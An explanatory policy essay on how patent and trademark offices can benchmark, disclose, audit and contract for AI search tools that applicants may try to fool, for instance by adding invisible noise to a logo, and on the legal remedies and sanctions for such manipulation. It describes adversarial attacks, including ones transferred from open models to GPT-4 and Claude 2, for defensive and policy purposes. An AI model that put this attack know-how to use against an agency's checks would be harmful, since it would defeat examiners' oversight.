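The obvious objection to independent review is that it uses up the time the model saved. If a hand search takes an hour, searching 824,000 filings would occupy more than 450 full-time examiners. Engstrom and Ho consider a related objection, that an agency should use a model that works for every case instead of reserving some for people.

They accept that this argument is persuasive for technology that an agency has thoroughly validated. But an agency doesn't yet know whether a new model works, and it uses the reserved cases to find out. At an hour each, 748 hand searches would take one examiner about five months. The second search and the panel might double that. A large office would then learn whether it is missing conflicts in 1 of every 200 filings, which is more than 4,000 a year if it receives 824,000.

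A small office can't absorb this work as easily. If it receives 5,000 applications a year, 748 is 15% of them. It could spread the benchmark over three years, or settle for detecting only a higher rate. If hand searches find 80% of hidden conflicts, 186 searches are enough to detect a rate of 1 in 50.

Giving every examiner more time for the same search may be a worse use of the money. *The Benefit of the Doubt*, a theoretical study of patent applicants who deliberately make their applications hard to assess, finds that more examination resources don't prevent this and may encourage it. It also finds, with supporting data, that applicants obfuscate more when examiners are more lenient. The paper's model doesn't cover image or document search, but its results are a reason not to assume that a larger budget will deter manipulation.

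An office that still searches by code and word, as the USPTO does for trademarks, already does most of the independent review as part of its normal work. Keeping that review becomes a tradeoff later, when someone proposes to save an examiner ten minutes per application by relying on the image search alone. The office should run the benchmark before it accepts that proposal, while it still has examiners who can do the hand searches.

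## Choosing disclosure rules, contract terms and penalties

An office that has benchmarked its search knows roughly how many conflicts the search misses, and has to decide whom to tell. Applicants, courts and the owners of earlier marks have good reasons to ask how the model works, but a filing service trying to get around the model would want the same information.

### What to publish

An office doesn't have to publish everything about a model or nothing. Each item has its own uses:

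| Item | Use to the honest public | Use to an attacker | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence | People can ask about it and challenge it | Almost none | Publish |
| Its purpose, and what staff do with its output | Shows which decisions depend on it | Shows which other searches an attack must get past | Publish |
| Test results | Show how well it works | Show which alterations succeed | Publish error rates, delay details of attacks |
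| Features and cut-offs | People can correct wrong data about themselves | Show which answers to change | Depends on the stakes |
| Code | Little, without the training data | Some help in building a copy | Auditors and courts |
| Weights | Almost none | White-box access | Auditors and courts, under supervision |
| Public queries | Applicants can avoid conflicts | Free practice | Offer, with limits |

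The hardest disclosure decisions concern a tool's features and cut-offs. Engstrom and colleagues think that publishing technical details may suit programmes that allocate welfare benefits but can ruin an enforcement tool. They also suggest inviting public comment on the score at which a tool flags someone as high-risk, because that score determines how many innocent people it flags and how many offenders it misses. But a food plant that knew the score could try to stay below it. An agency could instead ask the public how many clean plants inspectors should visit to catch one dirty one, then set the score privately to match.

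### Explaining a refusal without opening the model

Rai (2019), in *Machine Learning at the Patent Office*, argues that a patent office can explain its decisions adequately without being fully transparent about its search. For example, if an examiner rejects an application for an ice cream machine because of an older patent on a freezing drum, the applicant can read that patent and argue that its drum works differently. The applicant has little need to know how the examiner found it.

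Rai allows for one harder case, in which the office relies on the model to show that two inventions are related. An examiner can reject an invention as obvious only by citing documents from the same field or ones reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. If the examiner cites a paper-drying drum against a drum for making ice cream, the applicant may object that no ice cream engineer would have looked there. The office would then have to explain how the model measures similarity. Rai thinks it could probably do so with a general account of the algorithm and its training, without releasing the code and data needed to rebuild the model.

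How much explanation an agency owes also depends on what a person stands to lose. Rai contrasts patent search with a case in Houston, where teachers could lose their jobs over scores from a secret algorithm. In 2017 a federal court let their due process claim go ahead. A patent applicant has a weaker claim, since the US Supreme Court treats granted patents as property but doesn't treat applications that way.

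Rai thinks full transparency also has drawbacks. It deters suppliers who rely on trade secrets. In 2018 the USPTO told potential suppliers of a patent search tool that "black box solutions will not be accepted". AI Patents, which had won a contract in 2016 to start developing such a tool, did not get a second contract and said transparency was an obstacle. Transparency also makes the system easier to game. Companies already use public examination records to predict how strict each examining unit will be, and sell the predictions to applicants who want to avoid strict units.

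US courts have for this reason let the IRS keep its audit-selection scores secret under the Freedom of Information Act's law enforcement exemption. The USPTO can't use that exemption because it is not an enforcement agency. Rai suggests that a contractor's trade secrets could provide a legal basis for secrecy instead. But then the public's access to a model would depend on who built it, which has little to do with how easily applicants could game it.

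Rai's argument works best for documents that the search finds. A manipulator tries to make the search miss a relevant document, which leaves the parties no document to argue about. The owner of the fox-and-mug mark is not a party to the coffee roaster's application and may never learn that a search took place. That owner would benefit more from published recall figures than from code. Rai does want agencies to publish performance data and to have full access to any private algorithm they rely on, with courts able to review confidential details in private.

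### What secrecy can still protect

Hiding a model doesn't stop people from attacking it through a substitute model or repeated queries. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 started as attacks on an open model.

Keeping a model's weights secret can still make an attack less effective. In the invented test of an image search, recall fell to 5% under noise computed with full access, but only to 65% under noise computed on a public model. Secrecy therefore prevented most of the damage from noise, though it gave no protection against restyling.

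The office might as well keep the model's weights secret, since the public loses little from this. But it should test the model as if the weights had leaked.

### Letting auditors in

A confidential audit lets outsiders examine the model without making it public. Casper and colleagues compare the kinds of access an auditor might have. An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but failing to find one proves little. An auditor with white-box access can compute much stronger attacks. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors the documentation, training data, code and results of the developer's own tests, which they call outside-the-box access.

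Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access to a model without losing control of it. A remote interface can run the auditor's programs on the model and return the results while the weights stay on the owner's computers. The auditor can write and debug the programs on a mock version first. Auditors can also work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, and sign confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. A clever user of the remote interface could still reconstruct the weights from some internal values, and they call the interface's design an open research problem.

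AI companies have strong incentives to limit what auditors see, but a government office can make access a condition of buying the model.

For the fox search, an auditor could compute noise for the 400 known conflicts on the office's own machines and keep the altered logos there. The published report would give the auditor's level of access, the strength of the attack and the change in recall. Publishing a recall of 5% under attack would encourage people to try the attack, so the office could withhold the figure for 90 days while it strengthens the search. It should then publish the figure whether or not the repair worked, so that it can't withhold a bad result indefinitely by leaving the repair unfinished.

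### The supplier's other customers

An office's supplier may also work for the people whose applications the office examines, as the USPTO's patent classification contractor did in 2020. Engstrom and colleagues worried that such a company could share what it knew about the tool, and that only richer applicants could afford its services.

The same conflict may not exist today, because the USPTO has since developed other classification tools. Image search has a milder form of the problem, because an applicant could practise on the related versions that Clarivate sells to law firms. Clarivate sells these versions openly, and nothing suggests that it has misused its position.

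Federal purchasing rules tell contracting officers to look for conflicts of interest early, and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before they award a contract. The USPTO follows these rules as guidance. Engstrom and colleagues found it unclear how well agencies manage such conflicts in practice. A contract could deal with the main risks through terms like these:

- The supplier lists everything it sells to applicants, and staff who work on the office's model do no work for those customers during the project or for a year afterwards.
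- The supplier names any public model it has built on, and tests whether logos altered to mislead its commercial products also mislead the office's version.
- The office and its auditors can test the exact version in use, with access to its gradients, and can publish the results.
- The supplier reports within three days if someone steals the weights or if a customer finds an alteration that works, including one that works on a related product.
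- No update goes live until the office has run its own test set on it, and the previous version remains available for a year.

The right to publish matters because suppliers can use trade secrecy to hide poor performance. Engstrom and colleagues mention that the Department of Homeland Security could not explain the failure rates of its iris scanners because the technology was proprietary. Keeping the previous version lets staff undo a bad update and rerun an old search when a conflict emerges.

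These terms will raise the price and may put off some bidders. An office that builds its own model does not need most of these terms and leaks less information, but it has to hire engineers on government salaries. Small offices could share the cost by buying and auditing a model together.

### What current rules require

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, where a model's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, monitor them and provide human oversight. The memorandum does not specifically require tests with adversarial inputs. The USPTO could argue that its trademark tools are not high-impact, because an attorney makes the decision.

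M-25-22 covers purchases under solicitations issued since about October 2025. It directs agencies to secure contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate what they buy, and to keep suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without permission. An office could cite it to support the testing terms above, but would have to write the adversarial tests into the contract.

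European law is more explicit. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders' attempts to change their outputs and, where appropriate, to have measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts, and does not include trademark or patent examination. One entry covers systems that help a judicial authority research and apply the law. A lawyer might try to extend that entry to an office's appeal board, but an examiner is not a judicial authority.

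Article 15 therefore probably doesn't apply to trademark examination. For uses on the list, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest, so a benefits agency should check which date now applies. A trademark office can still copy Article 15's list of attacks into a contract.

### If the altered fox gets through

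Suppose the roaster's altered drawing works, so the image search and the examiner both miss the fox-and-mug mark and the office publishes the application. The earlier mark's owner normally has 30 days to oppose it, but can ask for up to 180 days from publication. If the owner does nothing, the office registers the roaster's mark.

The owner can still petition to cancel the registration. For five years, it can do so on the ground that shoppers would confuse the two marks. After that, it needs another ground, such as fraud or the roaster's abandonment of the mark.

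The earlier calculation ended at registration, which had a 6% chance and was worth $30,000. Now suppose the $30,000 is spread over ten years. In half of cases, the owner notices the fox in a shop and has the registration cancelled after three years. The roaster has then enjoyed only $9,000 of benefit and has to spend $40,000 on new packaging and signs. On average, the registration is worth

0.5 × $30,000 + 0.5 × ($9,000 − $40,000) = −$500

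The average value of the attempt has fallen from $1,800 to slightly below zero, before subtracting the specialist's fee. Late discovery hurts the roaster because it has built a business on the logo by then. But if the owner is a small firm with only a 10% chance of noticing, the registration is worth $23,900 on average and the attempt is worth $1,434. How well the remedy works therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the owner watches the market.

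Other remedies depend less on the owner:

| Remedy | Who starts it | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of protest before registration | Anyone with evidence | Possibly the application, if the examiner agrees |
| Opposition | Someone the registration would harm | The application |
| Cancellation for confusion, within five years | Someone the registration harms | The registration |
| Cancellation for non-use | Anyone, or the office | Protection for goods it never sold |
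| Damages for a false declaration | Someone it injured, in court | Money |
| Administrative sanctions | The office | Every filing in the order, and the right to file |

The USPTO is most active against unused marks and false filings. By September 2026 it had cancelled more than 100,000 unused goods and services from trademark registrations, mostly on its own initiative, according to its *Celebrating 100k unused goods and services canceled from trademark registrations* (2026). Most of these proceedings targeted registrations connected to fake online shops. They would not affect the roaster, because it sells coffee under the fox mark.

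An office can make trademark owners more vigilant by telling them about similar new applications. The EUIPO already writes to the owners of earlier EU marks that its search has found. If the roaster's drawing has misled that search, the owner gets no letter. The office should therefore choose the recipients with a different search from the one its examiners use.

### Whether altering pixels breaks a rule

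No existing rule clearly forbids an applicant from adding faint noise to a drawing. A drawing must be a substantially exact representation of the mark as the applicant uses it, and a drawing of a fox with invisible noise added still looks exactly like the fox on the applicant's packaging.

The oath is a bigger problem for the roaster. Trademark applicants swear that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, nobody else has the right to use a mark so similar that it would be likely to cause confusion. The roaster's lawyer had found the fox-and-mug mark before filing, but that alone doesn't make the oath false, because the roaster may have believed that shoppers would tell the two foxes apart. Cancelling a registration for fraud requires proof of intent to deceive, which is usually hard to find. Here the altered file would be some evidence of that intent, since the roaster had little reason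 to hide a mark it considered harmless.

Anyone who files a trademark document certifies that it has no improper purpose. The USPTO's 2025 *Final Order for Sanctions* against Stelcore Management Services treated misleading information and efforts to circumvent the office's rules as violations of this certification. An alteration intended to defeat the examiner's search might well be a violation too, but no published decision is known to have applied the rule to one.

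The gap is widest for a filing service that adds noise to every client's logo, because the clients may know of no earlier mark and so their oaths are true. Engstrom and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the USPTO clarify applicants' duties to cover this kind of conduct. The office could do so by requiring every filer to declare that nobody has altered the files to change how its software classifies or retrieves them. If someone had, the declaration would be false whether or not an earlier mark existed. The wording has to specify this purpose because designers also compress and retouch pictures for ordinary reasons. It also shouldn't cover restyling the mark itself, since a roaster that really sells coffee under a green fox logo has told the truth about its mark.

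Patent applicants have a stricter duty. They must disclose everything they know that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent, and a court may refuse to enforce the whole patent if they deliberately deceive the office. An applicant who rewords claims to hide a known earlier patent, without disclosing it, therefore risks being unable to enforce its own. But patent law does not require applicants to search for earlier patents, so one who avoids looking has little to disclose. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that examiners could also reject applications that use strange terms to thwart a search, under the existing requirement to describe and claim an invention clearly.

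### Mass sanctions and borrowed names

The USPTO has shown it can punish bulk filers on a large scale. On 6 August 2025 it sanctioned a foreign filing firm for faking signatures and submitting fake specimens, and terminated more than 52,000 applications and registrations (USPTO, 2025). According to Mondaq, the firm is also permanently barred from filing trademark documents. In the six months to May 2026 the office issued 11 more orders covering about 10,500 filings, according to the USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026). The offences in these announcements include false signatures, unlicensed legal practice and invented fees, but none involves a drawing altered to mislead a model.

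Such penalties suit the filing service that adds noise to a thousand logos. Suppose the office has only a 0.1% chance of tracing any one altered logo back to the service. The chance that it traces at least one of the thousand is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Working in bulk lowers the service's cost per logo. But if tracing one logo leads the office to terminate all thousand applications, the service risks losing all of them for a small profit on each.

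Sanctions against a filing service also harm its clients. According to the USPTO's *Administrative sanctions process*, an applicant usually can't revive a terminated application without proving that the office included it in the sanctions by mistake. In the Stelcore case, the office said that the owners could apply again, but each new application gets its own filing date. A client who knew nothing of the fraud could lose priority to a competitor who filed in the meantime. Clients therefore have a reason to choose their filing services carefully, though many will not know what to look for.

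Sanctions also depend on knowing who filed. Since August 2019, applicants based abroad have needed a US-licensed attorney, which gives dishonest firms a reason to borrow attorneys' names. The firm in the August 2025 case first sought attorneys' cooperation, then misused their credentials. One attorney was the attorney of record for more than 8,000 applications and registrations, according to Leydig (2025), a law firm. Stelcore admitted entering a US attorney's signature on documents it had prepared itself.

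In January 2026 the office threatened to sanction Shenzhen Huanyee Intellectual Property over more than 19,000 submissions, accusing it of using US attorneys' names, credentials and signatures (Bloomberg Government, *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm*, 2026). *USPTO Seeks 'Serious Sanctions' For Chinese Co.'s 19K Apps* (Varona, 2026) reports that the attorneys had not reviewed the applications and that some submissions came three minutes or less apart. The office had already sanctioned a firm of the same name in 2021 (USPTO, *Final Order for Sanctions*), over what JD Supra puts at more than 15,000 submissions. If it is the same firm, the 2021 order did not stop it from making more submissions.

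In an old, undated notice, *Safeguarding attorney information from improper use in trademark filings*, the USPTO advised attorneys to search its database for their own names. An office could do this for them by emailing the attorney, at an address it has already verified, whenever a new filing uses the attorney's name. It could also question filings that arrive faster than anyone could read them. These checks also protect the model, because query limits and searches for suspicious patterns work only if the office can tell which filings come from the same person.

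### Who can afford to game the model

If large firms are better at gaming an agency's model, small firms bear more of the enforcement. Engstrom and colleagues expect public support for such tools to fall if people think the rich can rig them.

Disclosure can widen or narrow the gap between large and small applicants, depending on what is disclosed. Suppose it costs $50,000 to work out from an office's published records which wording leads to a lenient patent unit, and knowing this is worth $50 per application. Only a company with more than 1,000 applications would profit, unless someone sold the results to smaller applicants. Full secrecy also favours rich applicants, because they can hire people who used to work for the supplier. The public image search narrows the gap, since a small business can use it free to check a logo before paying a designer. If an office closed the search to stop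 attackers, small businesses would be hurt most, because large companies could keep using commercial tools.

Penalties can be unequal too. A large company can treat a fixed fine as a cost of doing business, but a penalty of losing every related filing grows with the number of filings it makes. Opposition and cancellation favour owners who can pay for a watching service and a lawyer. Free notices of similar applications would help small owners watch for conflicts, but would not cover their legal fees.

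### Doing without the model

Engstrom and colleagues write that an agency should sometimes not build an algorithm, especially if it would start an expensive arms race without making decisions better. Whether that applies to an image search depends on what the search replaces.

In the earlier example, a code search found 70% of conflicts, an image search of unaltered logos found 80%, and the two together found 94%. Suppose 1% of conflicts involve a logo altered so that the image search always misses it. The two searches together would still find 0.99 × 94% + 0.01 × 70%, or about 93.8%, which is about a quarter of a percentage point less than before. If the office stopped using the image search because of that loss, it would find only 70% of conflicts, a drop of nearly 24 points.

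If the image search replaces the code search, the office finds 0.99 × 80%, or about 79%, of conflicts. That is still better than the 70% found with codes alone, but every altered logo now gets through, so more applicants have a reason to alter theirs. Once more than one conflict in eight involves an altered logo, the office would do better with the code search alone, because the image search would find less than 0.875 × 80%, or 70%.

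An agency that uses a model to choose whom to inspect has no second search to catch what the model misses. If it lacks the resources to keep some inspections random, or to check the model's mistakes, it has a stronger case for not using the model.
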